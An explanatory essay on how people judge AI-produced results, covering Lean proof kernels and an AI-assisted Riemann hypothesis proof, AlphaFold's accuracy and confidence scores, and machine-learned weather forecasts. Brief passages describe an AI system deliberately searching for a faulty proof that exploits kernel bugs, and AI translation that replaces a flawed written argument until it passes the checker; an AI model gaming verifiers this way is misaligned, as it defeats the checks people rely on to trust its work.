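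If Lam had found a plane, anyone could have confirmed it by checking 6,105 pairs of lines. A search that finds nothing leaves much less to check, because the result looks the same whether no plane exists or the program missed one. Lam raised this problem himself. Undetected memory errors reportedly occurred about once in 1,000 hours on the type of computer he used, so he expected two or three during the search. He thought they were very unlikely to matter. Earlier work had shown that any plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 of the patterns from which the program started, so the program would have had many chances to find it, and a few random errors could hardly have made it miss them all.

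This is a good answer to random faults but not to programming mistakes, which could make a program miss the same thing every time. In 2011 an independent search also found no plane. Ten years later Curtis Bright and his colleagues translated the problem into a set of logical formulas and gave it to general-purpose solvers. The solvers produce certificates, records showing that a formula has no solution, which a separate program can check. The team also found no plane, but its intermediate results disagreed with those of both earlier searches.

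The earlier searches had therefore agreed on the right answer even though each apparently contained mistakes. Agreement between two such searches is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that misses solutions also reports none. Comparing the programs' intermediate counts is more informative, because a mistake would probably make those counts differ. The certificates are stronger evidence than either search, though people still have to check that the formulas describe projective planes correctly.

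### What a proof assistant leaves people to trust

A reader of a formal proof can leave the reasoning to the kernel, but still has to trust the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the kernel itself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to test these in Lean, especially when the code was written by AI.

A wrong statement can look right. Buzzard gives two lines of code that seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that if n is at least 3, no two nth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another nth power. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

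Definitions can go wrong in the same way, and there may be far more of them to read. Gonthier had to define precisely when two regions of a map are adjacent. If touching at a corner counted, four square countries that meet at a point would all need different colours, and a country surrounding them would need a fifth. All his definitions of this kind took about 230 lines. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the essential definitions took about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

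Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom managed to prove it. This argument is reasonable for a classification theorem, since a mistake in the description of one group would probably leave that group off the list and make the theorem false. But a successful proof would not reveal a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that nothing satisfies.

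An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use. Someone could add another that asserted the theorem itself, and the kernel would then accept a one-line proof. However, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this is easy to detect.

The kernel is the hardest of the four for an ordinary mathematician to judge. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though the disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition.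 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a repair ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

Users can guard against such bugs by running a second kernel that someone else has written. But one such kernel, nanoda, had also accepted Kumar's proof. Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had a separate bug, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and the proof passed only because the copy that checked it was a week out of date. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both kernels up to date.

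Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, is less impressed with independent checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well, and writes that he knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura's argument is stronger for honest mistakes. If each of two kernels would wrongly accept one faulty proof in 1,000, and their bugs are unrelated, both would accept about one in a million. But the calculation fails when a person or an AI system searches for a faulty proof that passes both, as the Collatz case shows. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

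Joachim Breitner's own response was a kernel that has been proved consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes how Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote both the kernel, called con-leche, and the proof. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method can never accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the argument is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it. A faulty compiler could still introduce errors, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in another programming language.

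### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche was about a month old when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. People announce proofs of this hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge published only Lean code, in 175,187 files. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at about 60,000 pages and reports that he later called his figure a joke. A referee who read 20 pages every working day would need 12 years to finish.

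The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and gives another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes below any large number stays close to a known estimate.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if zeta of *s* is zero, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so −2(*n* + 1) gives the intended values −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the true zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

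The rest of the meaning depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta, which specialists have examined. Loeffler and Stoll described their formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit it. A trial is more convincing for a similar reason when the researchers choose which outcome to measure before it starts.

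Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, began checking within hours. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the code compiled without errors on the day of the release. Nanoda, running 80 threads, then checked the full proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche checked it in just over three. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean gave no verdict because it could not handle one type of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

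Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, started again from Alpöge's files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes compiling the files, listing the axioms and checking the proof with two kernels. All of these steps had finished without errors by 21 November. That day the maintainers of Lean and its library announced their "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four tests in turn.

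| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code is broken or incomplete | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others compiled it | No errors |
| It assumes something unproved | Sutherland and Rubinstein listed its axioms | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| It proves a different theorem | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| A bug in the kernel let it through | Several independent kernels checked it, including nanoda and con-leche | All accepted it |

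Comparing the statements was important because a word could have been redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used nothing but Mathlib, and the two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. The kernels also worked from an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so any malicious code in the release could not have interfered with them.

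These checks also address the complaint, repeated in Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that some definitions in the middle of the proof are vacuous. Such definitions may be useless or confusing to someone trying to follow the argument, but they cannot make the final theorem false, because it is stated in Mathlib's terms and the kernels confirmed that it follows.

A more interesting worry is how much of the checking involved Claude. Claude worked out much of the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude to run their checks. But the verdicts came from programs that anyone can run, so the case for the proof doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own work. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and two of the kernels that accepted it, Lean's own and nanoda, are years older than con-leche.

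Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, produced the shorter version that followed on 25 November. Rubinstein puts it at about 76,000 lines in its compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. (Fukui's figure of 113,000 may refer to another version.) The compact edition proves the same theorems, and all six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it. The Riemann hypothesis would still be unproved only if Mathlib's one-sentence definition were wrong in a way that number theorists have missed, or if several different kernels had failed on two very different pieces of code. Either is much less likely than the 1% doubt that remained about Kepler's conjecture in 2003.

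Alpöge's release also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions related to zeta, called Dirichlet L-functions. Readers need to be more careful here, because the release supplies its own statements instead of using ones already in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of the clauses need the word "strictly". Some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so the hypothesis is true only if it is limited to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Alpöge's statements do this correctly. No kernel could have confirmed that, but a reader can in an afternoon.

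### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explains that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the proof for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before anyone announced it. He now asked readers to check the proof quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

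About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, which they had found with the help of AI models (quoted in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Number 10 reports Conrad as saying that the manuscript is "undergoing major revision" and that experts cannot judge the method until the revision is done. In late November the manuscript was still an unverified draft. None of these accounts says whether the problems are fatal.

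The hypothesis is now known to be true, but Masullo's proof of it could still be wrong, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was. Alpöge's result shows only that Masullo was not trying to prove something impossible. If the method works, his manuscript could be more useful to mathematicians than 17 million lines of code, since a specialist can read 940 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were and puts Alpöge's last.

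The usual way of checking proofs does badly in this comparison. After months of work by an excellent referee, nobody could say whether Masullo's proof was correct, but a day was enough to settle the question for a proof about 60 times as long. The comparison is slightly unfair to Conrad, who was also helping to improve the manuscript and was reading a draft that nobody had meant to publish yet. Alpöge and Claude had also done the slowest part before the release, by putting every step into a form that a program could check. The same work took Hales and his colleagues 11 years for their own proof.

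### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

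This is to be expected, since a kernel would not accept a step with the wrong sign. But more than three of the roughly 400 papers without code may be wrong, because that count includes only papers in which someone had found a fatal error within a day, and hardly anyone had read the others. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each paper, checking them all would take one person about 17 years. Specialists could share the work, but few people know enough about any one of these problems to judge a new solution, and most of them have other things to do.

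Readers also can't assume that the papers with code are correct. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with it does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. When Buzzard wrote in November, many of the papers had not yet been through all four of his tests, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

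Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written argument may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and conclude that the formal version does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it until the result passes the kernel's check. This matters to anyone who borrows a step from the written paper, though not to someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true.

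Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation every time, so someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal proof with the written one. The result concerns all possible texts, so it does not show that people or AI systems will fail on a typical paper. Gonthier and Hales both turned long written proofs into formal ones.

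If a paper has no code, a mathematician who wants to use its theorem can read the proof, formalise it or wait for somebody else to do so. Formalising takes much less work with AI, which Anthropic has used to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, and he told the company that he could not vouch for the result until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

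## Trusting a source by its record on answers that can be checked

When nobody can check an answer directly, people can look at how often its source has been right about other questions. Early in 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had to judge a letter this way. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the port of Madras with no university degree, had sent him about 120 formulas with almost no proofs.

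### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

Hardy already knew some of the formulas, and he proved a few others, though with more trouble than he expected. But he could not prove several that contained continued fractions, in which each denominator contains a further fraction. He decided that these must be true too because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them" (quoted by IIT Kanpur).

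Hardy did not treat Ramanujan's results as proved, however. His reply, part of which appears in the University of St Andrews' *8th February*, divides them into those that were known or easy to derive, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important. He told Ramanujan that he needed to see some proofs before he could judge the results properly. Yet five days earlier, according to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, he had written to the India Office about bringing Ramanujan to Cambridge. Hardy thought Ramanujan's record was good enough to justify inviting him, but not to accept his theorems without proof. This was sensible, because a mistaken invitation would waste a little money, whereas other mathematicians might build on a false theorem for years.

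Suppose Hardy had checked 20 of Ramanujan's formulas and found them all true. If he had chosen them at random, he could have been fairly confident that fewer than one in seven of all the formulas were false, because at that error rate 20 random formulas would all be true only about one time in 20. But the formulas he could check were the ones closest to what he already knew, and the others were stranger and probably harder, so his 20 successes were weaker evidence about those. His remark about imagination gives some further reason to trust them, but that reason comes from the formulas themselves and not from Ramanujan's record.

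Hardy was right about the formulas. Stephen Wolfram has checked them with his company's mathematical software, Mathematica, and in *Who Was Ramanujan?* he calls them "essentially all correct". Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were less reliable. Berndt (1994) notes that the letters of 1913 included formulas for the number of primes up to any given number. Ramanujan believed that the error would stay small however large the number was. The best known of these formulas is off by less than one for the primes below 1,000, but by about 1,800 for those below 10 billion, and the error eventually exceeds any limit. He had in effect overlooked the zeros of the zeta function that the Riemann hypothesis is about.

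Ramanujan was slow to explain how he had found his results. In *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*, a letter of April 1913, he denied being afraid that anyone would steal his method and said he was reluctant because it was new. When Hardy saw an argument about primes, he found several gaps in it. In a letter that IMSc reproduces, he called the argument remarkable and ingenious but warned that the theory of primes is "full of pitfalls".

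Ramanujan was therefore reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, and Hardy could not have learned this from the formulas alone. The difference probably came from how Ramanujan could test his own work. Calculating a few decimal places is usually enough to show that a formula for a particular number is false, but a false claim about all large numbers can pass every calculation a person has time to do by hand.

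### How CASP tests predictions

Biologists needed a fairer way to build up a record for programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but reading the sequence of amino acids is easy. In the early 1990s several groups reported that they could predict the shape from the sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that some of these successes may have been "postdiction" by groups that already knew the shapes.

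In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, a blind test held every two years. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure give the organisers its sequence but keep the structure secret. The rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) forbid them to describe the structure in a paper, preprint or conference talk until the predictions are in. The organisers publish the sequence, and research groups submit predictions by a deadline. Assessors, who know the groups only by number, then compare the predictions with the measured structure. They cannot compete in a category they assess.

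The usual score for a single protein is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as they can and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 96% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 84.

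Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the GDT scale. A score of about 20 is little better than random, at 50 the overall fold is right, and above 80 more and more of the details are right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. One badly misplaced loop affects the GDT less than it would an average error, because it lowers the score only for the atoms in that loop.

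### AlphaFold2 in 2020

In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best of the other groups scored below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The result was so good that the assessors wondered whether to believe it. They knew the system only as group 427, and one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory could test the system on a protein that spans the cell membrane of a microbe. The laboratory had had X-ray data from the protein for almost a decade but had been unable to work out its structure. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to reconstruct a shape,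 but crystallographers can often recover it if they start from a model close to the true structure. The laboratory asked group 427 for a prediction and used it to solve the structure easily.

This was only one protein, but in one respect it was a better test than the rest of CASP, because nobody knew the structure and so nobody could have leaked it. A poor prediction would also have been unlikely to fit the X-ray data by accident.

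Still, fewer than 100 protein structures were in the 2020 test. Jumper and colleagues also tried AlphaFold2 on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after its training data ended, leaving out those that closely resembled a protein in the training data. The typical error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than in CASP but much better than earlier programs had managed. (They were scoring whole chains here, which is harder than scoring the separate compact parts, called domains.)

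### The latest rounds

Later CASP rounds show uneven progress. The table gives the main results for 2024, mostly from Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

| What groups had to predict | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | For most, as close to experiment as experimental error allows |
| Several proteins joined together | Good on average, but often wrong for antibodies attached to their targets |
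| RNA | Poor unless someone had already measured a similar structure |
| Where a small molecule sits on a protein | About half of AlphaFold 3's answers accurate enough for a chemist |
| How strongly it binds | Weak, even for groups that received the measured structures |
| Proteins with several shapes | Poor, with one good result |

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* adds that groups found the right overall fold for every individual protein in the test. For proteins joined together, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rates more than 30% of the targets as very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. The result for binding strength amounts to ranking about 71% of pairs of molecules correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

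AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor, uses much the same approach for RNA and small molecules as for proteins. A biologist who had seen only its results on single proteins would have badly overestimated its accuracy on RNA. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it does worse on RNA mainly because there are too few measured RNA structures to learn from. This suggests, as a rough rule, that such a predictor will fail where measured structures are scarce, but the blind test was still needed to confirm it.

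The 2026 round ended with a conference in Rome in late November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself. A first place shows that a team did better than its rivals, but its answers may still not have been accurate enough to use.

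CASP scores from 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones because the organisers looked for difficult proteins. They told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably too easy. Choosing difficult proteins is a good way to find weaknesses, but average scores could fall even if every program had improved. Measuring how often predictions for ordinary proteins are right requires a sample of ordinary proteins.

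### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Good average accuracy is of limited use to a biologist studying one protein, so AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. pLDDT estimates the prediction's score on another measure of accuracy, the local distance difference test (LDDT). To calculate the LDDT, researchers take pairs of atoms that are near each other in the measured structure and count how many are about the same distance apart in the prediction. They repeat this with different margins of error, typically 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the results.

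*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how the network learns to estimate this. During training, a small part of the network receives the same internal numbers that produce the shape and estimates the LDDT, which the training program can calculate from the measured structure. For a new protein, nobody can calculate the true LDDT, so biologists use the estimate. Scores of at least 90 count as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and anything less as very low.

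Jumper and colleagues compared the confidence scores with the true accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains and found that the scores were about right on average. Chains with a confidence score of 90 had an average true score of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so the confidence scores account for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy. They are a good guide to which predictions to trust, but an individual prediction can be much better or worse than its score.

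A system can predict well without being able to tell which of its predictions are good. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), general-purpose AI coding agents predicted protein structures fairly well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. In the 2024 round of CASP, by contrast, AlphaFold2's own scores were better at picking out good models of single proteins than any method other groups had designed for the purpose.

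The pLDDT also estimates only local accuracy. Two domains can each have the right shape and a high score while the angle between them is wrong. To judge the angle, a biologist also has to check AlphaFold's separate estimate, the predicted aligned error.

### Tests against experimental maps

Some scientists suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, because laboratories also make mistakes. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by going back to the X-ray data. Crystallographers use such data to map where the electrons are, then build a model of the protein to fit the map. Terwilliger and colleagues made 102 maps without using the archived structures, but they did use AlphaFold, so any bias should have favoured the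 predictions.

The archived structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Bending the predictions to remove large-scale distortions raised their average only to 0.67.

This comparison is a little unfair, because crystallographers had built the archived structures to fit the same X-ray data. Proteins are also flexible, so the same protein can take a slightly different shape in another crystal. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystals to see how much difference to expect.

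| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Positions off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein measured in two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence scores ranked the predictions correctly by accuracy, but even the best predictions had about twice the error that differences between crystals would explain. Whether that error matters depends on the use. A biologist checking whether two proteins are distant relatives can tolerate an error of 1 ångström, but a chemist fitting a drug into a binding pocket often cannot.

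The side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone, were less accurate. Where AlphaFold's confidence was at least 70, about 20% of them differed substantially from the archived structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of measured structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at 733 amino acids that the original papers had mentioned by name, which often matter for what the protein does. Again, 7% contradicted the map, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for the amino acids that biologists cared about most.

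The sample was not typical of human proteins. In these 102 structures, 86% of the amino acids had a confidence above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, where another 42% are below 70. The estimate for low-confidence regions is based on only 2% of the sample, so it may be quite inaccurate.

### Where the predictions fail

Many of those low-confidence regions probably have no fixed shape. Biologists call them disordered, and some of them function in that state. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, which describes predictions for 98.5% of human proteins, explains that low confidence is expected in such regions. AlphaFold still produces a single shape for each one, and someone who ignores the confidence score could mistake that shape for a real one. CASP could not expose this problem very well, because it compares predictions with measured structures,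 and laboratories can seldom measure one for a disordered region.

The confidence scores are less helpful for proteins that switch between two folds. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins. They made more than 280,000 predictions and counted a protein as a success if both folds appeared at least once. Even by this generous standard, AlphaFold succeeded with only 32 of the 92, and most or all of these structures had probably been in its training data. It succeeded with one of seven proteins whose second fold became known only after training.

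The drop from 32 in 92 to one in seven is weak evidence for the memorisation described in the paper's title. If the true success rate were the same in both groups, a result as low as one in seven would occur about a quarter of the time. Chakravarty and colleagues have other evidence, including cases in which AlphaFold2 produced a structure from its training data when the sequences it was given indicated a different one.

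They also found that AlphaFold2's confidence scores, which were well calibrated for ordinary proteins, were misleading for this unusual group. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither of the protein's real folds, but among the predictions AlphaFold2 ranked highest, the share was nearly 70%. A biologist who kept only the most confident predictions would have done worse than one who chose at random.

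Mutations cause a similar problem. Changing one amino acid can make a protein fall apart, but the changed sequence is still so similar to those of related proteins that AlphaFold often predicts the same shape. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) list the effects of mutations among the tasks that were still difficult in the 2024 round of CASP. However, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that other programs can estimate a mutation's effect on stability as well from an AlphaFold structure as from a measured one.

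Drug designers most need to know whether newer programs have learned the physics of how molecules bind. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four programs that predict the structure of a protein and its attached molecule together. They began with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and all four programs put the ATP in roughly the right place. They then replaced every amino acid that touched the ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which removed almost everything that held the ATP there. All four programs still put it in the same place. When they instead used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have filled the pocket, two of the programs left the ATP entirely inside it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

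They repeated this with AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, it still put the molecule in the same place after they had destroyed the binding site. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the molecule in its original position, depending on how they had altered the site.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so Masters and colleagues relied on chemical reasoning about whether the molecules would still bind. That reasoning is safe enough when phenylalanine fills the pocket, but a few of the molecules might still have bound weakly in a pocket lined with glycine. The programs also have to put the molecule somewhere, even if it would not bind at all. Still, a program that had learned the physics should have changed its answer or reported lower confidence much more often.

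The practical consequences are less clear. The programs do very well on standard tests, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a study in which the same programs did far worse on combinations unlike those in their training data. However, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* notes that chemists searching for new drug molecules had found about as many, and of similar quality, with AlphaFold2 structures as with measured ones. This was surprising, since AlphaFold2 structures had done worse in tests on known molecules. In August 2026 the OpenBind project published 717 new structures of proteins with molecules attached. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes them as a way to test such programs.

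### How biologists use predictions

Philosophers disagree about whether a record like AlphaFold's can justify believing a single prediction, but biologists largely agree on how to use such predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating them as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and testing them by experiment whenever the details matter, especially when those details involve something AlphaFold leaves out, such as a bound drug.

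The X-ray method that Lupas's laboratory used in 2020 is now routine. Crystallographers start from a predicted structure and correct it against their data. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which this worked after every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Starting from a prediction in this way is an unusually safe way to rely on an unexplained result, because the crystallographer will notice if a badly wrong prediction does not fit the data.

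Biologists also keep predictions apart from measurements. Since 2006 the Protein Data Bank has accepted only structures based on experiments. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish AlphaFold's roughly 200 million predictions in a separate database, which colours each part of a structure by its confidence score. The American website of the Protein Data Bank has shown predictions beside measured structures since 2022, but marks the predictions with a different symbol.

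Keeping predicted structures separate from measured ones matters because laboratories had measured only about 100,000 different proteins when AlphaFold2 appeared, or one for every 2,000 predictions. If the two were mixed without labels, researchers would soon be scoring predictions against other predictions. Training on predictions is less of a problem. Jumper and colleagues improved AlphaFold2 by having it predict about 350,000 structures, then retraining it on the most confident ones together with the measured structures. They could tell whether this had helped only because they had measured structures to test it on.

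Read and colleagues, writing as editors of crystallography journals, had heard that some reviewers of papers and grants thought AlphaFold had made experiments unnecessary. They disagreed, partly because experiments turn up things nobody was looking for, such as an unexpected metal ion. They welcomed papers about predictions, but expected a paper about a new measured structure to add something to biological understanding. That change in standards is reasonable, because AlphaFold has made ordinary structures easier to obtain, and the experiments worth funding are increasingly the ones it cannot replace.

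### Weather forecasts

Forecasters can check a weather forecast for next Tuesday on Tuesday, whereas a protein prediction may go untested for years or forever. Forecasters can therefore build up a record faster than almost anyone else, and they have used such records to decide how far to rely on machine-learning forecasts.

A traditional weather forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then applies the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps. A machine-learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but doesn't use those equations. It is trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and it makes this prediction repeatedly to produce a forecast of ten days or more. Once trained, it needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

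In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model GraphCast had beaten the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Each measure covered one quantity, such as temperature, at one height in the atmosphere and one time ahead. The test used weather from 2018, which was not in GraphCast's training data. This was good evidence, but researchers who test on past weather already have the answers and may adjust a model until it does well on them.

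ECMWF, an intergovernmental organisation in Reading, England, made its own comparisons. Zied Ben Bouallègue and his colleagues there gave Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, the same starting data that the physical model uses every day, and scored both against later observations. Pangu-Weather was about as accurate overall, but its forecasts were too smooth and it made tropical cyclones too weak. From 2023 ECMWF also ran several machine-learned models every day and published their forecasts next to its own, so anyone could check them against the weather that followed.

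ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, and made it operational in February 2025 after more than a year of experimental forecasts. It was up to 20% better than the physical model on some measures. ECMWF still runs the physical model too, and continues to score both against weather stations, balloons and its own later estimates of the state of the atmosphere. The machine-learned model also depends on the traditional system for its starting point, so it could not have replaced that system entirely.

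Even daily scoring can mislead if the score is poor. Forecasters often use the average squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. A forecast that puts the storm in one town has no error half the time and a total squared error of 800 the other half, or 400 on average. A forecast of a 10 metres per second rise in both towns always has a total of 200. The second forecast has half the error, although it never predicts a storm as strong as the real one. A model trained to reduce this error will learn to blur its forecasts, which helps to explain why Pangu-Weather's were so smooth.

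Storm Ciarán struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Researchers at the University of Reading and elsewhere found that four machine-learned models had predicted its path and general structure well but had underestimated the strongest winds, which did most of the damage. ECMWF has since introduced a version of its model that produces many possible forecasts and was trained with a score that does not reward smoothing out such extremes.

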